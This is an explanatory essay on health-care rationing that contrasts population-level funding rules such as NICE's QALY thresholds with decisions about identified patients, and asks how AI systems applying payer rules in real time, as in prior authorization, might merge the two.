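# AI and the gap between rationing policy and decisions about identified people

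## Rationing rules and decisions about one person

Rationing means sharing out something scarce by rule or judgement rather than by ability to pay. In health care it usually happens in two steps. A public body or an insurer first decides what it will pay for across a population, and somebody else later decides what a particular patient will get. AI systems can now apply a payer's rules to each request as it arrives, so the two steps may no longer be separate.

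Suppose a new cancer drug costs £30,000 more per patient than the existing treatment and adds, on average, nine months of life in full health. A health service committee compares the cost with the benefit and declines to fund the drug. Its members have studied trial results and prices, but they do not know which patients their decision will affect. Some months later, a doctor sees a 52-year-old woman with this cancer, whose test results suggest that she would do better on the drug than the average trial patient. The doctor may well agree that the health service needs limits, but the doctor's ethical duty to this patient conflicts with them. In *Allocating limited health care resources* (2022), the American Medical Association (AMA) repeats its position that physicians must do everything in their power for each patient they treat, but concedes that scarcity makes this impossible for all patients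 at once. Even if every potential organ donor agreed to donate, there would not be enough hearts, livers and kidneys for everyone who could benefit.

The committee works at the policy level, where institutions set budgets, eligibility rules and priorities for a population. The doctor makes a decision about one person at the point of care.

### Statistical and individual lives

The standard terms for the people on each side of this contrast, individual lives and statistical lives, go back to "The Life You Save May Be Your Own", a 1968 essay by the American economist Thomas Schelling. To illustrate an individual life, Schelling imagined a six-year-old girl who needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will keep her alive until Christmas. Strangers would flood the post office with small change for her. To illustrate statistical lives, he imagined a news report that, without a sales tax,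 the hospitals of Massachusetts would deteriorate and slightly more people would die of preventable causes. Nobody can yet identify the people who would die, and hardly anyone would weep or write a cheque.

An identified person is someone already singled out as the one who will suffer or who is at high risk, even if nobody knows the person's name. A statistical person will also be harmed or saved, but nobody can yet pick that person out from a larger group. Philosophers and psychologists draw the line between the two in different places.

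Schelling wanted to give governments a practical way to value safety measures, at a time when putting a price on a life looked both offensive and impossible. Banzhaf (2013), in *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)*, describes his solution as a move from valuing lives to valuing risks, since people trade money against tiny risks all the time. Suppose that cleaner air in a city of one million people lowers each resident's risk of early death by one in 500,000. The policy is expected to save two lives. If the average resident would pay $10 for the reduction, the residents together would pay $10 million, or $5 million for each "statistical life".

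This method made it respectable to put a figure on life-saving, but Schelling thought it applied only to policy, not to decisions about a known person. *Statistical vs. identified lives in benefit-cost analysis* (Hammitt and Treich, 2007) quotes him as saying that the death of a named individual "cannot be treated straightforwardly as a consumer choice", because it involves guilt, awe and responsibility.

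### How much to provide, and who receives it

A second distinction comes from *Tragic Choices*, a 1978 book by the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt about how societies distribute things such as transplants and military service. The book separates first-order decisions, about how much of a good to provide, from second-order decisions, about who receives it. Bobbitt applied this distinction to ventilators in an article for TIME during the COVID-19 pandemic. How many to produce is a first-order decision. The second-order decisions are what he calls priority protocols, which are rules that rank the possible recipients, for example by putting the most vulnerable first or by holding a lottery.

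Second-order decisions can be made at the policy level as well as at the point of care. A hospital can write its ventilator protocol months before any patient arrives. Writing it is a second-order decision, but the protocol is still a policy for a population. The hospital therefore has three decisions to make: how many ventilators to buy, what protocol to follow, and whether a particular patient gets the available ventilator.

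The last of these can take considerable work even when a protocol exists. Perry and Zarsky (2022), in *Tragic Allocation Challenges in the COVID-19 Era*, discuss the common principle of saving the most lives. Under this principle, if a ventilator would give one patient a 90% chance of survival and another a 50% chance, the first patient should have it. They point out two gaps. Several patients may have roughly equal prospects, in which case the principle gives no basis for choosing among them. Patients also arrive and leave continuously, so nobody can rank the whole group in advance. McMahan (2007), in *Justice and Liability in Organ Allocation*, begins with an example of the first gap, in which two people will soon die without a transplant and the single available organ matches both perfectly. Selling the organ to the highest bidder or giving it to whoever needed it first would settle the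 matter, but either method would need a justification beyond the medical facts.

Where no protocol exists, doctors must make rationing decisions themselves. Bobbitt reports that a hospital in Paterson, New Jersey, and Elmhurst Hospital in New York both withdrew their protocols once the public learned of them. Bobbitt thinks the result is worse than a flawed protocol, because doctors who each serve their own patients without reservation can together produce gross inequalities of wealth and race that none of them intended. Bobbitt calls this the Hippocratic Paradox.

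Institutions have several reasons for keeping rationing rules separate from decisions about one person. One is that the public dislikes governments deciding directly how many people to save or who gets a transplant, a point Desmarais-Tremblay finds in Calabresi's later work in *Calabresi on Merit Goods*.

### The cost-effectiveness threshold

A health service can usually buy more of a drug, so the question in funding one is whether the money would do more good elsewhere. Many services answer it with a cost-effectiveness threshold, the most they will normally pay for a given gain in health.

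England's threshold is among the best known. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) appraises new treatments for the National Health Service (NHS). It measures benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which combine length and quality of life. One year in full health is one QALY, and a year in a health state valued at 0.5 is half a QALY. To measure quality of life, NICE prefers the EQ-5D, a short questionnaire on which people rate their mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. A mathematical model then turns the answers into a single number, using the general public's judgements of how bad different health states would be.

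NICE compares the new treatment with current care and divides the extra cost by the extra QALYs. The result is the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio, or ICER. The cancer drug above costs £30,000 more and adds 0.75 QALYs, so its ICER is £40,000 per QALY.

The standard range was £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY for many years. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States* (2025) notes that NICE had never formally raised it since its foundation in 1999. In April 2026, following a government decision, NICE raised the range to £25,000 to £35,000 (NICE, 2026). DIA Global Forum's *NICE Methods Changes* (2026) explains how such a range works. A treatment should cost less per QALY than the lower figure. Between the two figures, the committee also considers factors such as how uncertain the evidence is and how innovative the drug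 is. Above the upper figure, the treatment does not count as cost-effective. The cancer drug does not count as cost-effective under either the old range or the new one.

NICE makes exceptions to the range, using £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY for ultra-rare diseases and allowing somewhat higher prices for the most severe conditions. It recommends 91% of the treatments it evaluates, and it expects the new range to add three to five medicines a year.

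NICE holds that the elected government should decide overall spending in a tax-funded service, and it waited for a minister's direction before changing the range. So a minister sets the threshold, a committee applies it to a drug, and a doctor tells the patient the result. The change did not affect past refusals, because NICE does not routinely reopen them. If NICE rejected a drug in 2024 at £32,000 per QALY, the drug stays rejected unless its maker can show good reason for a new appraisal, so patients can go without it even though the same figure would now fall inside the range.

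### Executing policy in real time

An AI system executes policy in real time when it applies a rule meant for a population to the facts of one case and, within moments, returns a decision or a recommendation that staff normally follow. The obvious example is prior authorization, the approval that some insurers require before a patient receives a treatment. Traditionally, the doctor sends a request, a reviewer at the insurer checks the medical record against the coverage rules, and the doctor gets an answer hours or days later. An automated system can make the same check while the doctor is still placing the order. Medicare, the US public insurance programme that mainly covers older people, has begun piloting AI-assisted review.

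Speed by itself changes little. Pharmacy computers have checked prescriptions against lists of covered drugs for decades, and nobody thought the computers were making policy. Automating a rule is less simple when the rule leaves room for judgement. Many insurers cover only "medically necessary" care, and somebody has to decide what that means for each patient. A hundred human reviewers will interpret the phrase in slightly different ways, and each interpretation affects one reviewer's caseload. If one model handles every request, its interpretation is in effect the insurer's policy. An update that slightly changes that interpretation changes coverage for everyone at once, perhaps without any committee having discussed it.

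Such a system could also close some of the gaps Perry and Zarsky describe. It could re-rank patients whenever a new one arrives or a test result changes. A payer that raised its threshold could apply the new one overnight to every open request and, if it chose, to every past refusal.

None of this requires the system to decide how much there is to share out. *From fair predictions to just decisions*, a paper on data-driven allocation, defines the problem as one in which an institution has a fixed amount of a good and must choose which candidates get a unit of it, as when a public employment agency allocates places on its programmes. On this definition, people still make the first-order decision, how much to provide, and any merger is between the protocol for choosing candidates and its application to each one.

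### Four parts of the merger claim

The merger claim is that AI systems that carry out policy in real time remove the separation between the policy level and the point of care. It has four parts, about authority, information, valuation and answerability. Any one of them can be true without the others, and evidence for one often doesn't support the rest.

Authority over rules and over individual decisions merges when the same system sets or interprets a rule and also applies it. A model does this when it works out what "medically necessary" covers and then refuses a request, whereas a program that compares a patient's age with a published cut-off only applies a rule. An insurer might merge authority in this way but still have a named physician review each refusal, weigh the patient's interests separately and take responsibility for the outcome.

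A health authority that plans a screening programme normally knows that some people in the population will fall ill, but not which ones. A predictive model that assigns each person a risk can single out some of them in advance, so they change from statistical to identified people before the policy is decided. Hammitt and Treich show that this knowledge can change whether a policy is judged worthwhile, even when the expected number of deaths stays the same. In a simple case built on their model, two people have £100,000 each, and money is worth nothing to them once they are dead. A project would pay each of them £12,000 and expose one of them to a 20% risk of death.

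| What people know | Compensation needed | Total | Project's benefit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either person could be the one at risk, so each faces 10% | About £11,100 each | About £22,200 | £24,000 | Accept |
| One person faces 20%, the other faces none | £25,000 for one person | £25,000 | £24,000 | Reject |

The sum rises because the compensation a person needs grows faster than the risk. In the extreme case, the philosopher John Broome argued in 1978, no amount would compensate someone for certain death, so a project could be acceptable until the victim's name is known and infinitely wrong after that. Hammitt and Treich conclude that whether cost-benefit analysis favours identified people depends on what the information is about and how the analyst measures value. Information can also merge while the decisions stay separate, as when a doctor receives a risk score but remains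 free to ignore it.

Valuation merges when the same weights govern both rationing policy and decisions about individual patients. At present the committee considers what a QALY costs, while the doctor considers what would help this patient. Bobbitt's Hippocratic Paradox is a reason to want the committee's weights at the bedside too, but the early history that Banzhaf tells is a reason for caution. In 1950 the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force, finished a study of how best to bomb the Soviet Union. Its analysts had compared more than 400,000 combinations of bombs and bombers, and they recommended filling the sky with cheap, vulnerable propeller planes. They had given the crews' lives no weight because they saw no way to quantify them. Air Force commanders, many of them former pilots, were furious, and RAND revised its approach. The error came to light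 because people with different priorities looked at the result. If one set of weights governs both the plan and each case, people are less likely to notice a missing value. A doctor could also bring about this kind of merger without a computer, by privately refusing every treatment above £35,000 per QALY.

When no separate person answers for the individual case, responsibility for it merges with responsibility for the policy. A patient who asks why she cannot have a drug learns that the system applied the policy, but the people who wrote the policy never considered her. This can also happen without AI. In a hospital that draws lots for its last ventilator, somebody chose the rule, but nobody decided against the patient who lost. Perry and Zarsky observe that lotteries and queues let decision-makers keep a clean conscience and also exclude patients' own stories from the allocation.

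## Why institutions keep the two decisions apart

Writers in philosophy, medical ethics, economics, political science and law give five different reasons for separating rationing rules from decisions about patients. An automated system would affect each reason differently.

### Justifying a rule and justifying a decision

In "Two Concepts of Rules" (1955), the philosopher John Rawls distinguished justifying a practice from justifying an action that falls under it. His main example is punishment. In it, J is in prison because a court found J guilty of robbing a bank, while the state imprisons people at all in order to protect the public. Both reasons can be right because they answer different questions. A judge looks back at what J did, while a legislator looks ahead to the effects of the law.

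On this view, the doctor who tells the 52-year-old woman that the health service will not fund her cancer drug needs only a rule that the committee can defend and that covers her case. The doctor does not have to show that refusing her does the most good.

Rawls also imagined "telishment", an institution that gives both jobs to the same officials. They may convict someone they know to be innocent whenever they think this will deter enough crime. One such conviction might look beneficial, but the institution is much harder to defend, because nobody could tell whether a convicted person was guilty or feel safe from being convicted next. In health care, the equivalent would be an official who could set aside the coverage criteria whenever this seemed best overall, so that no patient could rely on them.

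This argument works better for some rules than for others. A batter who asks for a fourth strike because it would be best on this occasion has misunderstood baseball, since the rules create the game. Other rules only summarise what has usually worked, and Rawls accepted that anyone may reconsider such a rule in a particular case. A rule that refuses a drug because of its average cost-effectiveness looks more like a summary. If the woman's test results mean that she would gain 1.2 QALYs instead of the average 0.75, the drug costs £25,000 per QALY in her case, at the bottom of NICE's current range. Another philosopher, J. J. C. Smart, called it "rule worship" to follow a rule when breaking it would clearly do more good. The committee could reply that many doctors would make similar claims for their patients, and that it wrote the rule partly to avoid judging every claim.

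A system keeps Rawls's distinction if it only checks requests against published criteria, but loses it if it is designed to maximise total health with each decision. It would then be refusing the woman because of a calculation about everyone else, and she could not point to any criterion she had failed to meet.

### Loyalty to the patient

The American physician Norman Levinsky gave a different reason for separation in "The Doctor's Master" (1984). He argued that doctors must do everything they believe may benefit each patient, whatever it costs society. He compared the doctor to a defence lawyer, who must use every ethical means to help a client even if the trial is expensive and a guilty person may go free. Society may limit care, but the treating doctor should not be the one to do it. This is partly a matter of trust, because a patient told she does not need a scan has to know that her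 doctor is not saving money for somebody else.

Opponents of this view defend bedside rationing, in which a doctor withholds beneficial care from a patient to save resources. The physician Peter Ubel argued in *Pricing Life* (2000) that doctors cannot avoid it and should sometimes do it openly. Hurst and Danis's *A Framework for Rationing by Clinical Judgment* (2007) adopts Ubel's broad definition of rationing, which covers any mechanism that lets people go without beneficial services. By that definition, a doctor rations care by sending a surgical patient home while a very small risk of a blood clot remains, which few people would call immoral.

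Hurst and Danis describe three situations in which doctors ration by their own judgement:

- Patients compete directly, as when two people need the last intensive care bed.
- A patient competes with people who have not yet asked for anything. For example, a healthy 40-year-old wants a flu vaccination during a shortage, while clinics are still vaccinating the elderly.
- Nobody is competing, but the benefit may be too small for the cost. A woman has both heart disease and breast cancer that has spread. Guidelines for heart disease recommend a statin, and her doctor has to decide whether she would gain enough from it.

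Levinsky's principle helps little in the first situation if the same doctor treats both patients. It is more persuasive in the third, where it may be unclear who gains from the saving. Rosoff (2017), in *Who Should Ration?*, discusses Mr J, a 58-year-old man with kidney failure who has been mostly homeless for eight years. In winter he comes to a hospital's emergency department up to ten times a week, and he gets most of his dialysis there or on the wards. His doctors consider this a waste of resources and want to move him to hospice care, although he is able to decide for himself and wants to go on living as he does. When a transplant programme does not offer a liver to one patient, Rosoff points out, another patient gets it, but ending Mr J's dialysis would not make dialysis available to anyone else.

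Hurst and Danis accept bedside rationing, but only within a closed system, where one patient's sacrifice benefits others and that patient could benefit from theirs in turn. That condition would also rule out this case. So the two sides disagree less about Mr J than about whether a doctor should ever ration when the savings do reach other patients.

If a payer's automated system made the final decision, the function Levinsky describes would be lost, because nobody in the process would be acting for the patient. The function survives if the doctor can still take the patient's side, for instance by appealing. Software could address Rosoff's point about savings better than a doctor could, because a system that manages a fixed budget could record how the money saved by each refusal was spent, which a doctor on a ward cannot know.

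### Experiments on one patient and many

Levinsky and Ubel disagree about what doctors should do. The physician Donald Redelmeier and the psychologist Amos Tversky reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1990 that doctors actually decide differently when they think about one patient instead of many.

Nautilus' *Bias in the ER* (2017), an excerpt from a book by Michael Lewis, traces the study to a puzzle about gambling. The economist Paul Samuelson had offered a colleague an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. The colleague refused a single bet but was willing to take 100. Each bet is worth $50 on average, and over 100 bets the chance of losing money is below one in 2,000. Tversky asked Redelmeier for a medical equivalent. Redelmeier suggested that a doctor sees patients one at a time, as if each were a single bet, while a health policy maker deals with the whole series.

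They tested this by giving written cases to physicians and students. Some respondents read about one patient and others about a group of comparable patients. Physicians who considered one patient were more likely to order additional tests and less likely to ask about organ donation. Another case involved a blood condition and a treatment that was beneficial on average but risky. Students recommended the treatment more often for one woman than for a group of women. Samuelson's bet would suggest the opposite, since a favourable gamble usually becomes more attractive with repetition.

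Many doctors wrote to the journal to object. Redelmeier and Tversky replied that the discrepancy "exists in the mind of the physician" and was not simply the familiar conflict between a patient's interests and society's. It makes no sense to endorse a treatment in each individual case and reject it in general.

Later researchers mostly failed to find the difference. In *Further Explorations of Medical Decisions for Individuals and for Groups* (2000), Dekay, Nickerson and colleagues gave the blood-condition case to 1,013 prospective jurors. The number of patients did not significantly affect how strongly the jurors recommended treatment. When the researchers reworded the answer options and counted only whether jurors were for or against treatment, the jurors favoured it more often for the group than for the individual, the reverse of the original result.

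The difference Redelmeier and Tversky found may have come from their wording, because they described risks as probabilities when they asked about one patient and as frequencies when they asked about a group. In *Are medical treatments for individuals and groups like single-play and multiple-play gambles?*, DeKay, Hershey and colleagues (2006) varied the wording and the number of patients separately. They asked 69 resident physicians and medical students and 99 undergraduates to imagine a flu strain that would infect 600 of every 1,000 people. Each participant ranked nine vaccines and the option of no vaccine. All the vaccines prevented some flu but caused some reactions twice as bad as flu. The best one would leave 150 people with flu and 50 with a reaction.

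On average, people ranked having no vaccine 8.39 out of 10 when they thought about one patient and 8.18 when they thought about 1,000, where 10 is the worst rank. The difference was not statistically significant. DeKay and colleagues also compared the effects of the number of patients across studies, on a scale where 0.02 is small and 0.15 is medium. The effect was 0.045 for the blood condition in Redelmeier and Tversky's study, 0.0035 in the exact repetition in 2000, and 0.0026 in the flu study. The flu study had a 78% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original one, so its result alone could be due to chance. But at least four other studies had also found no significant difference, including one that compared physicians' willingness to prescribe a drug to a patient with their willingness to recommend it in a guideline.

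DeKay and colleagues suggest that people do not add up health outcomes across patients the way they add up money. Five wins of $200 and five losses of $100 make a net gain of $500. If five patients each gain ten years of life and five others each lose two, the net gain is 40 years, but that does nothing for the five who lost. People who refuse to add the years will probably decide for one patient and apply the same decision to everyone. In a 1992 study by Redelmeier and Tversky, where the same patient with knee pain received a treatment repeatedly, people did treat the decision like a repeated bet.

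There is little evidence that the number of patients by itself changes what people think of a risky treatment. The failed replications concern treatments, vaccinations and prescriptions, and do not test the original findings on extra tests and organ donation. No one in these studies met a patient, so they do not measure the effect of facing someone who is asking for help. Donation experiments come closer to measuring that.

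### Commitment

A rule written in advance can also protect an institution from its own later choices. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling explained how a buyer can gain by giving up the freedom to pay more. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows this. The seller can hold out for nearly that much. But if the buyer has made a binding bet with someone else to forfeit $5,000 on paying more than $16,000, a price of $17,000 would cost the buyer $22,000 in total. The seller then has to settle for $16,000 or lose the sale.

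The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott extended this idea to government policy in "Rules Rather than Discretion" (1977). They called a plan time-inconsistent if a government that chooses it as the best plan today will have good reason to abandon it later, even though nothing unexpected has happened. One of their examples is building on a flood plain. It would be best if nobody built there, and a government may announce that it will not pay for flood defences. But once the houses exist, protecting them is the better choice, and because builders can predict this, they build.

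A drug company can reason in the same way. At £35,000 per QALY, a drug that adds 0.75 QALYs can cost at most £26,250 more than existing treatment. A company that expects ministers to give in once patients appear on television can keep the extra price at £30,000. With 1,000 patients a year, the health service would pay £3.75 million more for the same benefit, enough to buy about 107 QALYs elsewhere. Each exception may seem right when a particular patient asks for it, but the expectation of exceptions raises the price for every patient treated.

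Kydland and Prescott's argument is weaker when a request contains new information. The woman whose test results suggest an unusually large benefit is asking for an exception, but she is also telling the committee something it did not know when it wrote the rule. A committee that refuses to hear any requests will avoid pressure to make exceptions but miss this information. Commitments also fail, as happened in 2011 when the British government set up a Cancer Drugs Fund for England, which paid for drugs NICE had rejected.

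Automation would probably help an institution keep to its policy when a patient pleads for an exception. A program that checks fixed criteria gives the same answer however moving the patient's story is, although a language model that reads the doctor's letter might give a different one. But the people who control the program can still give in. A minister or executive who wants an exception no longer has to persuade a hundred reviewers, because one engineer can change a setting. To guard against this, the institution would need a law, contract or published procedure that makes changes to the program slow and visible.

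### Discretion at the front line

According to the commitment argument, departures from a rule are dangerous. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky showed why they are also unavoidable. Teachers, police officers, social workers and other public employees who deal with people directly have too many cases and too little time, and their instructions are often vague or contradictory. So they have to use their own judgement, and the routines they develop become, in effect, the policy that the public experiences.

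If Lipsky is right, making policy was never completely separate from applying it. An AI system that interprets "medically necessary" is doing what reviewers and clerks have always done.

Discretion lets staff correct a rule that produces a bad result in a case its writers did not foresee. Hurst and Danis give the example of a patient recovering from an uncomplicated heart attack. Research has shown that keeping such patients in hospital for more than three days is not cost-effective, but inpatient care is much cheaper in this patient's area. A doctor can ask whether the finding applies there. Guideline writers could add an exception for local prices, but they could not list every such fact in advance.

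Staff also use discretion badly. Lipsky described "creaming", in which overworked officials favour the clients most likely to make their results look good. According to *Conscientious Non-objection in Intensive Care*, whether a patient can get into intensive care may depend on which doctor is on duty, and families often don't know that doctors differ. *Medical rationing choices of laypeople and clinicians are often illogical* tests whether people choosing between patients make two known errors. One is the attraction effect, in which people prefer an option after seeing a third that is clearly worse than it. The other is the compromise effect, in which an option gains support because it now lies between two extremes. Both laypeople and clinicians often made choices that conflicted with principles they had endorsed.

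Liver transplants in the United States show what can happen when a rule replaces discretion. Transplant doctors used to argue for the urgency of their own patients' cases, much as Levinsky would want, and there were significant racial and ethnic disparities among recipients. The transplant system then adopted the MELD score, which uses a few blood measurements to rank patients by the severity of their liver disease. Rosoff credits the score with almost eliminating subjective discrimination, because a persuasive doctor could no longer move a patient up the list. But one of the measurements, creatinine, depends partly on muscle mass, so the score understated how ill many women were until the US transplant network changed the formula in 2023.

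### From front-line staff to system designers

The public administration scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described where discretion goes when a computer takes over the decisions. "From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies" (2002) draws on Dutch agencies that handled student grants and traffic fines. They set out three stages:

1. In a street-level bureaucracy, officials meet applicants or read their files and decide each case. Computers, if there are any, only store information.
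2. In a screen-level bureaucracy, officials enter the facts into a program that guides them through the decision, which leaves them less room to depart from the standard answer.
3. In a system-level bureaucracy, the program decides. A camera photographs a speeding car, the computer finds the owner from the number plate, and the fine goes out by post. The remaining staff build the system, manage it or answer questions from the public.

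Discretion remains in the third stage because laws contain vague terms that somebody has to turn into instructions a computer can follow. If students who live away from home get a larger grant, a programmer or legal adviser must specify what counts as living away from home. These designers make the choice once for the whole country, often without a parliamentary debate or court ruling on the point, whereas a front-line official could make it separately for each unusual family. Bovens and Zouridis therefore argued that constitutional checks, including public inspection of the systems' decision rules, should extend to the designers.

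Their account fits high-volume decisions that depend on a few simple facts, which decisions about medical necessity do not. They also assume that a designer writes each rule. In a system that learns from past decisions, the designers choose the examples and the measure of success, and nobody may write down what "medically necessary" means. Front-line staff have still lost power over the decisions, but it is harder to identify the person who used that power.

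An automated system that follows fixed instructions would lose most of the corrective function Lipsky describes, since it can make only the exceptions its designers foresaw. A modern language model could keep more of it. Given the full medical record and local prices, it might detect that the three-day finding does not suit the heart attack patient. If one human reviewer in twenty misreads a clause, about 5% of the affected patients get a wrong answer, and a patient who applies again will probably reach a different reviewer. A misreading by the only model would affect all of them, and applying again would not help. But such an error is easier to detect, and the payer can correct it in one step.

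### Hiding a conflict of values

The arguments so far assume that an institution is willing to explain its reasons. In *Tragic Choices*, Calabresi and Bobbitt argued that separating the two decisions is useful partly because it makes a full explanation unnecessary. A society may hold that life has no price and also refuse to pay for every treatment that would save one. It cannot openly defend both positions. If it sets a budget before any patients are identified and later lets doctors or a lottery choose among them, the scarcity looks like something nobody chose. Every method of choosing violates some value, so, they argued, societies switch methods when the violation becomes too visible.

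The history of dialysis in the United States fits this pattern. In the early 1960s a clinic in Seattle could treat only a few of the people with kidney failure. A committee made up mostly of laypeople chose among the medically suitable patients, considering such things as their jobs, families and church activities. A 1962 article in *Life* magazine made the committee famous, and critics accused it of rewarding middle-class respectability. Ten years later Congress extended Medicare to nearly everyone with kidney failure. Nobody had to choose among dialysis patients after that, and Congress did not have to say who would go without something else to pay for their treatment. The same programme now covers much of Mr J's treatment, and his doctors have begun to ask again, in private, who should go without.

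When institutions conceal a choice, people cannot challenge it. Rosoff argues that in a democracy the public should debate how shared resources are distributed, and that these decisions should not be made only in the privacy of a hospital or a doctor's office. Calabresi and Bobbitt counted honesty among the values at stake and thought that a society loses something when it deceives itself. But openness does not guarantee a better rule. Publicity left the two hospitals that Bobbitt describes with no ventilator protocol.

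This kind of concealment is difficult for an institution that runs an automated system. Even if the developers never put a price on a year of life, an analyst with access to the system can submit invented patients who differ in only one respect. If the system approves a drug at £34,000 per QALY and refuses the same drug at £36,000, the threshold lies between the two. The analyst can test the effect of age, disability or postcode in the same way. Nobody could question a committee or a ward doctor thousands of times like this and expect consistent answers. If the payer keeps the system secret, it can still find out how much it is willing to spend to keep someone alive, but patients and doctors will see only one refusal at a time.

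## Who counts as identified, and what prediction changes

Several reasons for separating rationing rules from decisions about patients depend on timing. Committees set their rules before they know which patients will go without, and a model that predicts who will fall ill could change that. Writers use "identified" in several ways, and whether prediction would turn statistical people into identified ones depends on which meaning is used.

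### Definitions of an identified person

In *Identified Versus Statistical Lives*, Cohen, Daniels and Eyal (2015) define the identified person bias as a stronger inclination to help people "identified as those at high risk of great harm" than to help unidentified people who face or already suffer similar harm. The bias also includes a stronger inclination to avoid harming identified people. The definition covers groups as well as individuals. The unidentified, or statistical, people may already be ill, like someone with an undiagnosed cancer.

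This definition depends on who is in danger, not on whether anyone can predict who will be saved. Stefánsson's *Identified Person "Bias" as Decreasing Marginal Value of Chances* illustrates this with an extreme choice. One option will almost certainly save a person who would otherwise die. The other gives a one-in-a-million chance of survival to each of a million people, all of whom would otherwise die. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of the million survives is about 63%, and nobody can tell who it will be. All 1,000,001 people are at high risk, so the definition treats them alike and the bias favours neither option, even though this looks like a choice between an identified person and a statistical one.

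In *Reasonable Disagreement about Identified vs. Statistical Victims*, Daniels (2012) writes that people need not know a victim's name to count the victim as identified, and can accept "a very minimal form of identification". One of his examples is Jessica McClure, a child who fell into a well in Texas in 1987 and whose family received $700,000 in donations. His statistical victims include the children who will fall into wells next year if nobody caps the wells better, and the person who, judging by traffic records, will be in a serious car accident tomorrow. That person may be identified by tomorrow evening.

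Żuradzki (2018), in *The normative significance of identifiability*, makes finer distinctions among people whom a decision-maker cannot identify in advance. In his example, Alice and four other women are in danger. If you do nothing, Alice and one of the others will die. You can save Alice, or you can save whichever of the four would have died, but you cannot do both. Alice is an identified person. The others could fall into any of three categories:

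- A person is identifiable afterwards if you can find out who she is once you have acted. If you save Alice, one of the four dies, and you learn which.
- A person is unidentifiable if there is a fact about who she is but nobody can discover it. If you let Alice die, the other four all survive, and you may have no means of telling which of them owes you her life.
- A person is statistical in the strict sense if there is no such fact. Perhaps a random process would have picked the victim and you stopped it before it ran. Then it is not true of any particular woman that she would have died.

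Żuradzki thinks the people vaccination saves are probably statistical in the strict sense, because no fact determines which members of a large population would have died without it. He knows of no psychological experiment that distinguishes such people from unidentifiable ones.

Psychologists usually use a looser definition. Kłusek (2018), in *The Identified Victim Effect*, takes four features from their work. Identified victims are more vivid, because people have seen a picture or read about the family. Their need is certain. People judge their case after the accident or diagnosis. The risk is concentrated on them, so everyone in the group under discussion will suffer.

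### Name, individual, risk and story

These definitions conflate four conditions that can occur separately. People may know the victim's name. The victim may be a determinate individual, meaning that the facts at the time of the decision already settle who it is. The risk to the victim may be concentrated, meaning far higher than the risk to other people. And people may know the victim's story. All four were true of Jessica McClure by the time the donations arrived.

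In Stefánsson's main example, a mine has collapsed on one miner, who will die unless someone pays for an expensive rescue. The same money would lower the risk of death for 100 other miners by almost one percentage point each, so either choice saves about one life on average. Suppose the rescuers know only that somebody is knocking on a pipe, and have no name, no photograph and no family to interview. Most people would still say that the trapped miner is identified, because the rescuers know that a particular man is in extreme danger.

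A harder case is a victim whose identity is already fixed but unknown to anyone. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, discusses two thought experiments by the philosopher Michael Otsuka, called Dust and Wheel. In both, a comet carries a pathogen that will kill millions of people, and the government can stop it in either of two ways. With the first, Bob Johnson of Florida loses a leg. The second kills exactly one of forty million Californians. In Dust, a dust cloud kills the one resident who has a certain genetic predisposition, and nobody knows who that is. In Wheel, a giant roulette wheel in the sky picks the victim at random.

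As far as anyone knows, each Californian's risk is one in forty million in both cases. But in Dust, one resident is certain to die and the others are in no danger, while in Wheel, everyone shares the risk until the ball drops.

Steuwer imagines the president apologising to the victim. In Dust, the president could address Charlotte Williams of Santa Barbara or "the Californian with the genetic predisposition", and Steuwer thinks either apology would be as good as the other, because both address a single existing person and a name and birth date add nothing of moral importance. In Wheel, she would have no particular person to address yet.

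Steuwer reports and rejects a different view from the philosopher Johann Frick, who argues that if finding the victim would be impossible or too burdensome, the government should treat the case as one in which many people each face a small risk. The disagreement matters for prediction because software makes finding people cheaper. Testing forty million Californians for a gene might be unaffordable in one decade and routine in the next. On Frick's view, the victim's claim on the government would change when the test became affordable, whereas on Steuwer's view it would stay the same.

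| Person | Name known | Determinate individual | Concentrated risk | Story known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jessica McClure | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Miner knocking on a pipe | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Victim in Dust | No | Yes | Yes, but nobody knows on whom | No |
| Victim in Wheel | No | Not until the ball drops | No | No |
| Healthy patient whom a doctor has known for years | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

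Cohen and colleagues' definition requires concentrated risk and someone who has recognised it. It applies to the miner, even though nothing about him is vivid, but not to the healthy patient, who has everything that makes a person vivid but is not at high risk. A predictive model can supply both the concentrated risk and the recognition.

### A model that concentrates risk

Suppose that, as far as a health authority knows, each of 1,000 people has a 1% risk of dying from heart disease in the next year. The authority expects ten deaths. It then runs a model on their medical records.

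| | People | Risk for each | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model | 1,000 | 1% | 10 |
| After: high-risk group | 20 | 40% | 8 |
| After: everyone else | 980 | About 0.2% | 2 |

The authority still expects ten deaths, but it now expects eight of them to be among 2% of the population. Someone in that group is almost 200 times as likely to die as someone outside it.

This is useful even to an authority that has no special concern for identified people. If a treatment halves the risk of death, giving it to all 1,000 people would prevent five deaths, or one for every 200 people treated. Giving it only to the 20 would prevent four, or one for every five people treated. An authority that starts with the 20 may simply be trying to save as many lives as its budget allows. It would show the identified person bias only if it still chose them when the same money would save at least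 as many people elsewhere. Philosophers disagree about whether this bias is defensible.

Have the 20 become identified persons? *Statistical vs. identified lives in benefit-cost analysis* treats identification as a matter of degree. Hammitt and Treich imagine a two-stage lottery in which each person first draws a risk of death, then lives or dies at those odds. The lives are statistical while nobody knows the results of the first draw, and identified once people know them and the risks differ widely.

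By this standard the 20 have moved a long way towards being identified, though not as far as the miner. If the model had instead found eight people who were certain to die, they would be in his position. If it had found 100 people with a risk of 8%, eight deaths would still be expected, but it would be hard to call the members of the group identified. None of the definitions specifies how high a "high risk" has to be.

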